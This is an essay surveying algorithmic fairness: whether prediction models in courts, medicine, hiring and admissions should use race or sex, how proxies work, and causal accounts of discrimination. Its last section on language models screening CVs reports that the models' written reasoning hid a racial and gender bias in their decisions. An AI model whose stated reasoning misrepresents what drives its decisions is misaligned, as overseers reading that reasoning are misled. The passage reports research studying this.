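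Someone who objects to blind rules only because they are inaccurate must accept the status-aware rule in both cases. Nyarko and colleagues suggest instead building both models and using the status-aware one only if the protected group does better under it. That policy would release group A and also lend to it, but the reason for the policy is group A's welfare, so it relies again on the antisubordination view.

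The court example also assumes that we know who reoffends, but real models usually learn from new arrests. If the police keep arresting members of group A more readily, 40 people in each group might be arrested again even though only 20 in group A did anything serious. A status-aware model trained on those records would estimate a 40 percent risk for both groups. Knowing the group corrects for unequal policing in people's past records only if unequal policing doesn't also affect the outcome the model predicts.

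### What a score is worth as evidence

The blind scores in both examples are not calibrated within groups, since people with a score of 30 percent reoffend at a rate of 20 percent in one group and 40 percent in the other. The philosopher Brian Hedden thinks this is a serious fault. The dispute over COMPAS led to proofs that several statistical tests of fairness conflict when base rates differ. Hedden (2021) responds in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* that most of those tests are not requirements of fairness.

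Hedden imagines giving everyone a coin at random, labeled with its true chance of landing heads, and then sending people at random to one of two rooms. A predictor uses each label as the score and predicts heads if it is above one half. This is plainly fair to the people in both rooms. But suppose room A has 12 people with coins labeled 0.75 and 8 with coins labeled 0.125, while room B has 10 people with coins labeled 0.6 and 10 with coins labeled 0.4. If the coins land heads as often as their labels indicate, 10 of the 20 people in each room get heads, so the base rates are equal. The predictor still wrongly predicts heads for 3 of the 10 people in room A who get tails, and for 4 of the 10 in room B. It wrongly predicts tails for 1 of the 10 people in room A who get heads, and for 4 of the 10 in room B. Of the eleven statistical tests Hedden considers, this predictor passes only calibration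 within groups.

Hedden's positive argument for calibration is that without it, the same score would have different evidential value depending on the person's group, which seems to him to amount to treating people differently because of their group. In a footnote, he considers what to do if calibration and blindness conflict. Suppose the coins have no labels, but every coin in room A has a 0.1 chance of heads and every coin in room B has a 0.3 chance. Only a predictor that uses the room can be calibrated. He allows that this may be a real dilemma, but if one requirement has to go, he is inclined to drop blindness.

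Critics have raised several objections to the argument. Hertweck (2023), in *People are not coins*, summarizes a paper she wrote with Eleonora Viganò and others, in which they point out that a coin's label is information about that coin alone, whereas most predictions about people rely on what similar people did. Tests of fairness that don't matter for coins might therefore matter for people. Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, argues that we don't think a lack of calibration shows unfair bias in ordinary decisions such as hiring, and that it is hard to see why algorithms should be different.

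Another objection, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to Hu (2025), is that everyone belongs to many groups. A score that is calibrated for Black and white defendants can still be wrong for young Black women, or for people who have just lost a job. Only a perfect predictor would be calibrated for every group. A supporter of calibration can reply that race and sex matter more than other groupings, but must then appeal to more than accuracy to explain why.

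Calibration is also a very weak requirement. A court could give each person their group's base rate as a score, and the scores would be perfectly calibrated. But the court would be judging people by status alone, which nearly everyone in the dispute about individuality condemns. Hedden accepts that a calibrated score can be unfair in other ways, so his argument is best read as a reason to worry about a blind score that is badly miscalibrated for one group.

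### Sex and the risk of reoffending

Women reoffend less often than men with similar records. Nyarko and colleagues cite studies finding that risk scores that ignore sex overestimate women's risk. One of these studies, by Jennifer Skeem and others, is subtitled "The cost of treating women like men".

Because most defendants are men, a risk score blind to sex is closer to the men's reoffending rate than to the women's. Suppose that 80 percent of people with a certain record are men, and that 40 percent of the men and 25 percent of the women reoffend. The blind score for everyone with that record is then 37 percent, which is 3 points too low for the men and 12 points too high for the women.

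The best-known legal challenge is State v. Loomis (2016), in which Eric Loomis objected to a Wisconsin court's use of COMPAS in sentencing him, partly because the tool took account of his sex. The Wisconsin Supreme Court held that this did not violate his right to due process, because sex was included to make the predictions more accurate and he had not shown that it affected his sentence. The court did not decide whether using sex violates the constitutional guarantee of equal protection, and the US Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

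Loomis could still complain that his score was higher because of what other men had done. But if the invented numbers are roughly right, a blind score would have lowered his estimated risk only slightly and raised that of women with the same record by much more.

### Race in medical predictions

Doctors have argued for years about using race in prediction models, and they have better data than courts do. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues, 2023) used survey data on about 18,000 American adults to predict diabetes from age and body mass index, with and without race and ethnicity. Testing for diabetes is generally worthwhile if a patient's risk is above 1.5 percent. The model without race and ethnicity underestimated the risk for Asian, Black and Hispanic patients and overestimated it for White patients.

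For example, the blind model gives a 30-year-old Asian patient with a body mass index of 21.5 a risk of 1.15 percent, so the patient isn't tested, although the true risk is close to 2 percent. It gives a 40-year-old White patient with an index of 20.5 a risk of 1.9 percent, so the patient is tested, although the true risk is 1.3 percent. Overall, nearly 14 percent of Asian patients would miss a test that they could expect to benefit from, and about 9 percent of White patients would get a test whose burden outweighed its expected benefit. The blind model therefore harms both groups. Lending is different, because borrowers usually welcome a loan that the lender should have refused.

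Coots, Saghafian and colleagues (2023) gave the blind model more facts in *Reevaluating the Role of Race and Ethnicity in Diabetes Screening*, but the errors remained. The added facts included the patient's waist size, income and health insurance, whether the patient had enough to eat, and whether close relatives had diabetes.

Race may make a difference because of what is missing from the medical record, so the differences need not be genetic. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *New study suggests that sometimes, a race-based algorithm could improve health equity* reports on Anna Zink's research on family histories of disease. If a patient's relatives rarely saw a doctor, "no family history of cancer" may only mean that their cancers were never diagnosed. A model that uses the patient's race can give that entry less weight where it is less reliable.

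In *Patient-Centered Appraisal of Race-Free Clinical Risk Assessment*, the economist Charles Manski (2021) treats race as one predictor among others. Some critics say that doctors should use race only if they can point to a plausible cause of the difference, but Manski argues that a doctor who wants the best estimate for a patient doesn't need to know why a fact predicts disease. He also considers the claim that many patients find the use of race offensive, but thinks it would be a serious mistake to let that stop efforts to make predictions more accurate.

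Recent studies have found large errors in blind models for other diseases. Kerlikowske, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of race and ethnicity on advanced breast cancer risk prediction model*, used records of 931,186 women to test the effect of removing race from a model that helps decide how often women should have mammograms. For Black women who had annual mammograms, the blind model predicted only 61 percent of the advanced cancers that occurred. Among those who developed advanced cancer, the share rated as intermediate or high risk fell from 75.3 percent with the original model to 47.5 percent with the blind one.

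Leaving out race barely changed a common measure of accuracy, the chance that the model ranks a woman who will get advanced cancer above one who won't. That chance was 68.2 percent with race and 67.7 percent without it. A hospital that checked only this measure might conclude that leaving out race was harmless.

The model with race also has drawbacks. It puts 58.5 percent of all Black women in the intermediate or high category, compared with 24.1 percent for the blind model, and most of these women will never develop advanced cancer. It also flags fewer of the Asian women who do develop it, 6.1 percent instead of 16.7 percent. Kerlikowske and colleagues accept this lower detection rate because advanced cancer is much less common among Asian women.

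The American Heart Association left race out of its new heart disease risk equations, called PREVENT, because people might think including it implies that race is biological destiny. *Three-year cardiovascular risk prediction among people who use cocaine or methamphetamine*, published in June 2026, included race in its model. In that study, 35.9 percent of Black patients had a heart attack, stroke or similar event within three years, compared with 20.7 percent of White patients. Other variables in the model accounted for most of that gap, and removing race would have lowered the estimated risk for a typical Black patient by only about 3 percentage points.

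### Ranking applicants to college

In "Algorithmic Fairness" (2018), Jon Kleinberg, Jens Ludwig, Sendhil Mullainathan and Ashesh Rambachan apply the accuracy argument to college admission. They separate predicting how well each applicant will do from deciding whom to admit, two steps that people tend to conflate. A college that wants more Black students can set a different threshold for them, but it has no reason to want worse predictions. However many Black students it decides to admit, it will want those most likely to succeed.

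The four researchers tested this on data that followed American students from eighth grade in 1988 into adulthood, predicting their college grades from their school records with and without race. For any given share of Black students in the admitted class, using race in the predictions produced a class with better college grades. The main reason was that the blind model misranked Black applicants relative to one another. For example, if test scores predict college grades less well for Black students than for white students, a blind model gives the scores a weight that suits the white majority. It will then rank a Black applicant with high test scores and average school grades above another Black applicant who would do better in college.

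This is a good answer to anyone who supports blindness in order to help Black applicants. It has less force against someone who thinks a college shouldn't aim for any particular share, since they also object to the second step. College grades are also a narrow measure of what a college is for.

### How much accuracy is at stake

Coots and colleagues calculated that the errors in the diabetes model cost patients surprisingly little, given how alarming those errors look. They valued finding a case of diabetes at 70 times the cost of a test, so testing is worthwhile when the risk is above 1 in 70, or about 1.4 percent. If a test costs $100, including the patient's time, using race is worth an average of about $1.50 per person. Asian patients gain nearly $8 each, White patients $1.60, and Black and Hispanic patients a few cents.

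There are two reasons for this. First, most patients get the same advice from both models, including 84 percent of Asian patients and 97 percent of Black patients. Second, the rest have risks close to the threshold, where testing makes little difference. The Asian patient whose true risk is 2 percent loses an expected $40 by not being tested (0.02 × 70 − 1 = 0.4 times the cost of a test). The White patient whose true risk is 1.3 percent loses about $9 by being tested.

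*A Framework for Considering the Value of Race and Ethnicity in Estimating Disease Risk* (Coots, Saghafian and colleagues, 2025) found much the same for heart disease, breast cancer and lung cancer. Between 95 and 98 percent of people would get the same decision whether or not the model included race. If treating or screening someone who has, or will get, the disease counts as 1, the heart disease model that ignores race produces a net benefit of 388 per 10,000 people, and including race adds 2. No racial group gained more than 17 per 10,000 for any of the three diseases. These figures assume that the models with race are accurate and that everyone benefits equally from treatment.

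The gains from including race grow when treatment is scarce. If only the quarter of people at highest risk could get statins, drugs that prevent heart attacks, Black patients would gain about 80 per 10,000 from a model that included race, on top of the 533 from a race-blind model. Rationing raises the risk threshold above the point where treatment becomes worthwhile, so a patient who falls just short misses a treatment worth having.

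For a similar reason, the reassuring results don't apply to criminal courts. A wrong decision does little harm to a patient near the threshold because the test's harms and benefits both fall on her. In the example of the three arrests, the court's threshold balances public safety against liberty. A member of group A with a true risk of 20 percent is close to that threshold, so the court may regard detaining him as a small error, but he still spends months in jail.

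### When race makes a model worse

Adding race improves a prediction only if the model predicts the right thing. Doctors used to compare a patient's lung capacity with the average for the patient's race. The average for Black people was lower, so a Black patient with damaged lungs could pass as normal. In 2023 the European Respiratory Society and the American Thoracic Society endorsed equations without race. According to *Clinical Algorithms and the Legacy of Race-Based Correction* (2025), the change is estimated to have improved the diagnosis of lung disease in Black people and may also improve their access to transplants. The old equations may have described the averages correctly, but doctors need to know whether a patient's lungs are healthy. Matching the group's average doesn't show that, because poor living conditions can lower the average for a whole group.

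Licoppe, An and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the effect of race on machine learning models predicting hospital admissions*, trained models on 376,211 visits to a Boston emergency department. The models were 76.8 percent accurate whether or not they included race. But including race lowered the predicted chance of admission by about 3 percentage points for Black patients and 5 for Hispanic patients, and raised it by 2 for White patients. The models were trained to predict which patients doctors had admitted in the past, so if those doctors had been too reluctant to admit Black patients, including race would help a model reproduce that error.

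The study also shows how crude racial categories are. The hospital's records contained 33 entries for race and ethnicity, which the researchers reduced to five by keeping the first word of each and grouping the rest. Similarly, the category "Asian" in the diabetes study covers people with Indian, Chinese and Filipino ancestry, whose rates of diabetes differ.

The argument for using status also counts against broad racial categories. If a blind model misestimates Asian patients' risk by averaging them with everyone else, a model with one Asian category can make the same error by combining Asian groups whose risks differ. Suppose the blind model puts a patient's risk at 1.2 percent, the model with race puts it at 2 percent, and the true rate among people with her ancestry is 1.3 percent. The blind model's estimate is closer for her. A crude category can still improve predictions for most of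 its members, so this is mainly a reason to collect data on finer categories. But finer categories have fewer patients in each group, which makes the estimates less reliable.

### Blind models that do nearly as well

A blind model can sometimes make up for leaving out race by using better clinical information. The first version of UTICalc, a calculator that helps doctors decide whether a feverish child under two needs a catheter to test for a urinary infection, asked whether the child was Black. In 2022 its developers replaced that question with two others, about earlier infections and how long the fever had lasted. *A Decision-Theoretic Perspective on Fairness in Clinical Predictive Models* (Anderson, Shaikh and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions by the expected value of their decisions, where higher is better. The original scored 0.9504 and the new one 0.9499, a difference well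 within the margin of error.

Many individual decisions did change. The new version recommended a catheter for 27 Black children for whom the old one had not, and dropped the old one's recommendation for 7. Among the other children, it added a recommendation for 8 and dropped one for 35. The comparison included fewer than 300 children, so it could have missed a modest difference in outcomes.

Höltgen and Oliver (2025), in *Reconsidering Fairness Through Unawareness From the Perspective of Model Multiplicity*, argue more generally for blind models. Model multiplicity means that many models can fit the same data about equally well but lead to different decisions about particular people. Höltgen and Oliver trained models on US census records and data on Swiss job seekers, with and without sex, race or citizenship. Leaving out the characteristic never reduced accuracy by as much as 1 percent,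 and sometimes increased it. It also narrowed the gap between the groups' rates of favorable predictions by 15 to 80 percent.

Their simplest example predicts whether people in New York earn at least $50,000 a year. A model that uses education and sex predicts a high income for men with an associate's degree, but for women only if they have a master's. It therefore predicts high incomes for 47.7 percent of men and 21.2 percent of women. A model that uses education alone predicts them for 38.9 percent of men and 44.9 percent of women. The first model is right 70.0 percent of the time and the second 69.9 percent.

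The gap changes so much because logistic regression, a very common kind of model, adds or subtracts a fixed amount for being a woman before converting the total into a probability. An amount that raises a probability from 90 to 95 percent would raise one of 50 percent to 68 percent, so the adjustment has the most effect near 50 percent, where the threshold often lies. Accuracy barely changes because people near a 50 percent threshold are almost as likely to turn out one way as the other. The gains that Coots and colleagues found were small for much the same reason.

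Höltgen and Oliver apply this to an Austrian system designed to allocate job training. The system would have offered expensive training only to people with a medium risk of long-term unemployment. It lowered women's estimated chances of finding work, so it put 5 percent of women but only 3 percent of men in the high-risk group, which would not have been offered this training. Defenders said the system reflected people's real chances in the labor market. Höltgen and Oliver didn't have the Austrian data, so they built similar models from the Swiss records. In the more accurate of these, leaving out sex reduced the gap between women and men in the high-risk group from 4.4 to 1.6 percentage points, with a negligible loss of accuracy.

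These results undermine the claim that a status-aware model is simply the accurate one and that a blind model distorts it, but they don't show that blind scores are calibrated. In the New York example, the blind model slightly overestimates women's incomes at the threshold, and someone who agrees with Hedden could object to that even though it helps women. A model can also get a high share of predictions right while making large errors about a small group, as the breast cancer study shows. Höltgen and Oliver themselves warn against leaving out status by default, particularly in health care, and recommend testing both kinds of model.

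### What people say when they learn the cost

In July 2020, Nyarko and colleagues asked a representative sample of 1,009 American adults about tools that help judges decide whether to release defendants before trial. Among people who received no further information, 90 percent preferred a tool that ignored race to one that used it, and 65 percent preferred a tool that ignored sex. Many of them called using race immoral.

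Other participants first read a short passage on why some experts disagree. The passage on race gave Mayson's argument about three arrests, and the passage on sex explained that a blind tool overestimates the danger from women. The average answer then moved close to the midpoint between the two tools. Computer scientists and practicing lawyers, surveyed separately, shifted by similar amounts.

A third set of participants saw invented figures for how many defendants each tool would release. Support for the status-aware tool rose with the number of Black or female defendants it released. When it released fewer Black defendants than the blind tool, people answered almost exactly like those who had been told nothing. Nyarko and colleagues infer that most people initially assume a tool that uses race will be harsher on Black defendants.

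The experiment has limits. The 90 and 65 percent figures come from only 126 people, divided between the questions about race and sex. The passages presented one side and ended by calling the blind tool discriminatory, so a reply from a defender of blindness might have moved people back. An average near the midpoint means that people were divided or unsure, not that most of them wanted courts to use race.

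The surveys are evidence against the claim that nearly everyone considers the use of race forbidden whatever its effects, but they can't settle whether blindness is a duty, because people can be wrong about their duties. Nyarko and colleagues conclude that many people value blindness as a means of protecting disadvantaged groups. The results fit that conclusion, but people may instead believe that ignoring race is a real duty that a serious enough harm can outweigh, just as a person who takes promises seriously will break one to drive a neighbor to the hospital. Someone with that belief would also change her answer after reading the passage. Even people who said they cared most about treating defendants as individuals moved toward the status-aware tool, though by less than those who said they cared about results.

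Varying the size of the harm can help tell these people apart. Someone who cares only about how Black defendants fare should switch as soon as the status-aware tool treats them slightly better, while someone who believes in a duty to ignore status should switch only when the difference is large. When the invented figures were varied in this way, support for the status-aware tool rose with the number of Black defendants released. But it never reached the level that the passage had produced, even when the status-aware tool released 70 of every 100 Black defendants and the blind tool released 50. People may have been reluctant to give up a duty, or they may have been concerned about white defendants, since the same status-aware tool released only 30 of every 100 of them.

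## Whether leaving status out of a model removes its influence

Most people in those surveys at first wanted a tool that ignored race or sex, but deleting that information from the data may not produce one. Suppose a firm's managers used to rate applicants out of 100 and marked every woman down 10 points. Half of the applicants were women, half of the women listed a women's chess club on their CVs, and no man did. Men and women were equally good on average, and chess had nothing to do with the job. The firm now trains a model to predict the managers' ratings from the CVs, leaving out sex.

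Everyone who listed the club was a woman and lost 10 points, so the model takes 10 points off each applicant who lists it. Of the applicants who didn't list it, a third were women, so that group's ratings were too low by an average of 3.3 points, and the model takes 3.3 points off each of them. Women then lose an average of 6.7 points and men lose 3.3. Leaving out sex has only reduced the gap from 10 points to 3.3.

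The arithmetic is the same as for a biased recruiter who has to guess each applicant's sex, although here the model is only fitting averages. If k is the share of women who list the club, the gap is

10 × k / (2 − k).

It is zero when no woman lists the club, 3.3 when half of them do, 8.2 when nine in ten do, and the full 10 when they all do.

The model satisfies f(x,0) = f(x,1) in all these cases because it does not take sex as an input. Leaving out sex has also changed who gets the penalty. A woman outside the club now gets the same score as an equally good man, while a club member scores 6.7 points below both.

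Amazon had this problem with a program, begun in 2014, that rated job applicants from one to five stars. Jeffrey Dastin described it for Reuters in *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (2018). Amazon had trained the program on ten years of CVs, most of them from men. It marked down graduates of two women's colleges and CVs that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain". It also favored verbs such as "executed" and "captured", which were more common on male engineers' CVs. Engineers made it neutral toward the terms they had found, but they couldn't be sure it wouldn't treat other terms the same way, and Amazon disbanded the team by early 2017.

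Much of the technical criticism of blind models goes back to *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011), which lists "redundant encodings" of group membership among the ways to discriminate. Membership is redundantly encoded if it can still be inferred from the other data after it is deleted. In one of the paper's examples, a tracking network sorted visitors to a website into 66 groups by their browsing, location and shopping, so that a credit card company could choose which cards to show them. A company could use such groups to steer minority customers toward worse cards without asking about race.

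Dwork and colleagues propose limiting how differently a system may treat similar people. Someone, perhaps a regulator, publishes a measure, from 0 to 1, of how much any two applicants differ for the purpose at hand. Their chances of an interview may then differ by no more than that amount. If a woman in a chess club and a man differ by 0.05 and he has a 60 percent chance of an interview, she must have at least a 55 percent chance. This would rule out a large penalty for chess, but only if the people who write the measure know that chess is irrelevant. Dwork and colleagues admit that finding a good measure is one of the hardest parts of their scheme.

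### Deleting the proxies

The firm could also delete the chess club from the CVs. The model would then take 5 points off everybody, and the gap would disappear. This has no drawback if chess is irrelevant and the club is the only clue to an applicant's sex.

Real CVs contain many weak clues to an applicant's sex, and a model can combine them. Suppose each of ten details appears on 60 percent of women's CVs and 40 percent of men's. Any one of them lets a reader guess an applicant's sex correctly 60 percent of the time. If the details are independent, all ten together raise that to 73 percent, and a hundred raise it to about 98 percent. Real clues overlap, so the gain is smaller, but a firm still can't find the problem by looking for one or two suspicious items.

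In *Equal Protection Under Algorithms* (2020), Yang and Dobbie examine the tools courts use to predict what defendants will do if released before trial. They conclude that deleting every proxy for race is unlikely to work because nearly all the inputs are correlated with race. A tool without criminal history, employment or education would have little left to predict with.

### Training with status and deciding without it

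*Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models* (Pope and Sydnor, 2011) proposed a way to keep the useful part of a clue and remove the part that stands in for status. As in the call center example, the firm trains the model with sex included, then enters the same value, such as the average, for every applicant. Here the model assigns the managers' penalty to sex rather than to the club, so every applicant loses 5 points and the gap closes with the club still in the model.

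The advantage over deletion appears if chess club members really are better at the job. Suppose the managers gave members 4 extra points for this while still taking 10 points off for women. The table compares each group's score with an honest rating of someone outside the club.

| | Women in the club | Other women | Men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest rating | +4 | 0 | 0 |
| Past managers | −6 | −10 | 0 |
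| Model trained without sex | −6 | −3.3 | −3.3 |
| Model trained without sex or the club | −4 | −4 | −4 |
| Model trained with sex, average value entered for everyone | −1 | −5 | −5 |

Only the last model ranks the applicants as an honest manager would, with club members 4 points above everyone else. Its scores are all 5 points too low, but the firm can correct them by entering "male" for everybody.

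Pope and Sydnor tested their method on data from a US program that uses predictions to choose which unemployed workers get extra help. The method removed the proxy effects and predicted better than a model that left out the contentious variables. Yang and Dobbie tested a similar method on New York City's pretrial data, along with another that fits a model only to white defendants' records and then applies it to everyone. Both substantially reduced the number of Black defendants detained, compared with commonly used tools. Fitting a model only to men's records wouldn't work in the chess example, because no man lists the club, so those records contain no information about its value.

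Pope and Sydnor's method works only if the program can separate a penalty for sex from other penalties. Perhaps the managers disliked women's clubs and took 15 points off women who listed the club and 5 off other women. Assuming again that chess is irrelevant, the program will attribute 5 points to sex and 10 to the club. Entering the same sex for everyone then leaves club members 10 points behind other applicants, and the average woman 5 points behind the average man. The method also does not remove any real difference in skills that came from worse schools. Where sex does predict the outcome, giving everyone the same value makes the scores less accurate. Whether the law lets a firm use sex in training is a separate matter.

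### Equal results from a blind rule

Some firms want to equalize results as well as end the old penalty. They can use sex in training to find a rule that selects men and women at similar rates without taking sex as an input. *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?* (Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley, 2017) shows that such a rule can reward or punish people for irrelevant traits.

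The chess example shows why. Suppose the managers' bias is gone, but women have less experience, which justifiably lowers their scores by an average of 4 points. A firm that wants equal averages without giving experience less weight can raise women's scores relative to men's only by giving points for club membership. Half of the women belong to the club, so each member has to get 8 extra points. A woman who doesn't play chess gets none, even if she has the least experience.

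Lipton and colleagues ran an experiment with 2,000 invented applicants. Past employers had hired on experience alone, and men averaged 11 years of experience and women 5. The data also recorded hair length, which was irrelevant to the job, but women tended to have longer hair. A published method for equalizing results brought men's and women's hiring rates close together by favoring long hair. It rejected several short-haired women with more than 12 years of experience, who would have been hired under the old rule, and accepted some long-haired men who had too little experience to be hired under that rule.

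No employer would knowingly use hair length, so the researchers repeated the test with about 9,000 real applications to a master's program in computer science. The university had admitted men and women at nearly equal rates, and the researchers created a bias by relabeling a quarter of the admitted women as rejected. When they applied the equalizing method to a model trained on these data, 43 applicants went from admitted to rejected, including five women whose other details resembled men's.

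Openly using separate thresholds for men and women worked better than the blind equalizing method. With no constraint, the model admitted women at 71.4 percent of the men's rate. The blind method could raise that to 77.6 percent at most. Separate thresholds raised it to 78.3 percent with the same overall accuracy, and to about 100 percent with a further loss of accuracy of less than 1 percent. They also kept the order of applicants within each sex, so no woman lost her place to a less promising woman whose application looked more typical of women.

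Lipton and colleagues also prove that if status (a) can be worked out from the permitted facts (x), a blind rule can reproduce any status-aware rule. If a = g(x) for some formula g, then the rule f(x,a) can be rewritten as f(x,g(x)), which makes the same decisions but counts as blind because it has no entry for status. A firm could use this method to exclude women or to favor them. Few data sets reveal sex perfectly, but a firm that has promised both blindness and equal results has a reason to collect more facts like hair length. *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (2020) adds that the incentives such methods create may worsen the injustice the methods are supposed to reduce.

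### When a fact counts as a proxy

Anyone who wants to ban proxies has to say what one is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out several accounts. On the simplest, a fact is a proxy if it correlates strongly with status. The chess club shows how unclear this is, because everyone in the club is a woman but half of the women are outside it. The US Supreme Court faced a similar pattern in Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v. Feeney (1979), when a woman challenged Massachusetts's preference for veterans in civil service jobs. More than 98 percent of the state's veterans were men, but many men also lost out, and the Court declined to treat the preference as discrimination by sex.

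Under another definition, which the encyclopedia takes from Prince and Schwarcz's *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data* (2020), a fact is a proxy if it predicts the outcome only because it correlates with status. The chess club is a proxy if chess is irrelevant to the job. A postcode isn't a proxy for race in lending, because it also gives some information about an applicant's wealth. But by this test the club stops being a proxy as soon as its members are slightly better at the job, even though the blind model in the table still puts them below everyone else. It would make more sense to ask how much of a fact's weight comes from status, which Pope and Sydnor's method estimates.

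*Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (2017), by Anupam Datta and colleagues, defines a program as using a proxy if some step in its calculation, not necessarily an input, is strongly associated with status and affects the result. A program might combine ten harmless details into what amounts to a guess at someone's sex, and then use that guess. This definition catches more than a list of banned inputs would, but someone still has to decide which uses are acceptable, since a typing test can also correlate with sex.

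Other accounts depend on history or intent. Hellman has suggested that a postcode is a proxy for race because past housing discrimination helps explain why the two are correlated. The Court in Feeney looked for intent, and found no evidence that Massachusetts had adopted its preference to keep women out. Intent is less helpful with trained models. Nobody at Amazon seems to have wanted the program to mark down graduates of women's colleges, and the engineers tried to stop it.

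*The Algorithmic Racial Proxy*, an article in the California Law Review, argues that no statistical definition can settle what counts as a proxy for race, because choosing one requires a view about what is wrong with using race. That seems right, and people may reasonably use different definitions for different purposes. An engineer who wants to know whether a model could infer an applicant's sex should look at correlation, but a court deciding whether to punish the firm that used the model may care more about intent.

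### Whether status can be separated from the rest of life

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, reject the assumption behind the attempts at stricter blindness that sex is distinct from the facts associated with it. They start from a well-known study of graduate admissions at Berkeley, which accepted 44 percent of male applicants and 35 percent of female ones. The gap vanished when researchers compared applicants to the same department, because women had applied more often to departments that were harder to get into.

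The computer scientist Judea Pearl represents this case in a causal diagram. One path runs directly from sex to admission, and another runs through choice of department. To isolate the direct effect, which Pearl treats as discrimination, an analyst imagines changing an applicant's sex while holding the department fixed. The method works only if each arrow in the diagram can change without altering the others or the meaning of "sex".

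Hu and Kohler-Hausmann compare this to treating Catholicism as a cause of going to Mass. Attending Mass and believing in the resurrection are part of what makes someone Catholic, so they are not separate effects of Catholicism. If all Catholics gave up Sunday Mass and went to a synagogue on Saturdays, the word "Catholic" would no longer mean what it does now. Likewise, they say, part of what it means to be a man or a woman in our society is that more men than women apply to study math and that people associate math with men.

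Hu and Kohler-Hausmann support this by asking why anyone worries about sex discrimination in particular. An admissions officer who rejects people with attached earlobes, because a childhood bully had them, is unfair and irrational. But earlobes have no social meaning, and nobody would write a special law about them. If people with attached earlobes were pushed toward some careers and away from others, earlobes would come to matter as sex does. They conclude that these social patterns are what make a category such as sex a concern of justice.

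If they are right, a model that uses an applicant's department, career gaps or chess club is using part of what sex is. No model that predicts how people will fare in society could then be fully blind to sex, even if it satisfied the equation. They don't conclude that all such models discriminate wrongly, which would also require a moral argument. *The Algorithmic Racial Proxy* makes a similar point about race with the case of Bhagat Singh Thind, an Indian immigrant whose eligibility for US citizenship in the 1920s depended on whether judges considered him white. The question put to the Supreme Court mentioned his caste, ancestry and birthplace. Courts had used such facts to decide people's race, so it is odd to think that an analyst could now subtract race from them and leave something racially neutral.

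The argument is persuasive about what categories like sex mean, but it doesn't rule out tests on individual cases. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann accept that telling an employer one Catholic applicant never goes to Mass doesn't change what Catholicism is. An experimenter can still test whether that information changes the employer's decision.

Weinberger's *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination* (2023) defends tests of this kind in reply to Kohler-Hausmann's *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking* (2018). The earlier paper describes an imaginary society where Royals wear purple capes and everyone else must step off the sidewalk for them. Kohler-Hausmann says that a researcher who studied only the effect of capes would miss what being a Royal means. Weinberger agrees, but points out that putting a cape on a Non-Royal is still a good way to find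 out whether people treat Royals differently. Experiments that vary the names on job applications, like the one on ban-the-box laws, likewise change a signal of race, so the researchers don't need to change anyone's race or decide exactly what race is.

A signal can also be blocked. One study that Weinberger discusses compared traffic stops by day and by night, assuming that police can't see a driver's race in the dark. If Black drivers make up a larger share of stops by day than by night, that suggests officers are using race when they can see it.

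Weinberger admits that this approach works less well when there are many signals. After the 2016 US presidential debates, academics staged a play in which a man repeated Hillary Clinton's words and gestures and a woman repeated Donald Trump's. Many in the audience disliked the male Clinton more than they had disliked Clinton herself, partly because he smiled so much. Clinton's sex may still have mattered, because people may read the same smile differently on a man. A fair test might have to change the smiles, then the gestures, then the jokes, with no obvious place to stop.

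*What is perceived when race is perceived and why it matters* accepts that tests for discrimination are possible, but argues that each one depends on a theory of what race is and a theory of what fair treatment requires. *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (2025) proposes treating race as a summary of many lower-level features and stating which ones, so that others can dispute the list. Both positions are compatible with Weinberger's tests, but they require testers to defend their choice of signals.

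### Language models that read CVs

Choosing signals is harder when a language model reads the whole CV, because the firm never supplies a list of inputs. The model may infer sex or race from a name, college, hobby or writing style. Researchers have tested for this by changing one of these signals at a time.

In *Gender and Positional Biases in LLM-Based Hiring Decisions* (2025), David Rozado gave 22 models a job description and two CVs, one with a man's name and one with a woman's, and then swapped the names. Across 70 occupations, the models chose the candidate with the woman's name 56.9 percent of the time. Adding a line stating each candidate's gender increased this preference. When he replaced the names with "Candidate A" and "Candidate B", and balanced which sex got which label, the models chose men and women about equally often.

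The results for race were less consistent. In *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models* (2025), Jiafu An and colleagues had five models score about 361,000 invented CVs. The models scored women higher than similarly qualified men, but Black men lower than similarly qualified white men.

A model can react to a speaker's dialect even if nobody mentions race. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (2024), Valentin Hofmann and colleagues gave models similar statements in African American English and in standard American English, and asked what job the speaker probably had. The models matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs. Few people write a CV in dialect, but the result matters for firms that use a model to assess recorded interviews.

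Telling a model to ignore status is easy and sometimes works. In 2023, researchers at Anthropic found that instructions not to discriminate greatly reduced the differences in decisions by the company's model Claude 2. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) reports that such instructions can fail under more realistic conditions. When Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks added a company's name, a description of its culture and an order to accept only the top 10 percent of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points, in favor of Black candidates over white ones and women over men. The models' written reasoning showed no sign of this bias, so a manager who read it would have thought the models were following the instruction.

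Rozado's results suggest that removing names is more reliable than asking a model to ignore them, but the rest of the CV can still reveal a candidate's status. Karvonen and Marks found that models could also infer race from a candidate's college. *Degendering Resumes for Fair Algorithmic Resume Screening*, by Prasanna Parasurama and João Sedoc (2021), examined 709,000 real CVs from technology firms. Deleting the words that best predicted gender hid much of the information about it, but beyond a certain point the deletions also made the screening worse. Software that masks race in police reports for prosecutors has the same limit.

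Karvonen and Marks had more success by changing the model's internal calculations. They located the patterns of activity that track race and gender and set them to a neutral value while the model read a CV. This cut the differences in interview rates to below 2.5 percentage points in every test, and usually below 1. The method resembles Pope and Sydnor's because the model keeps what it learned about status in training but uses the same value for everyone when it decides. It requires access to the model's internal workings, which a firm that rents a model from another company usually doesn't have.

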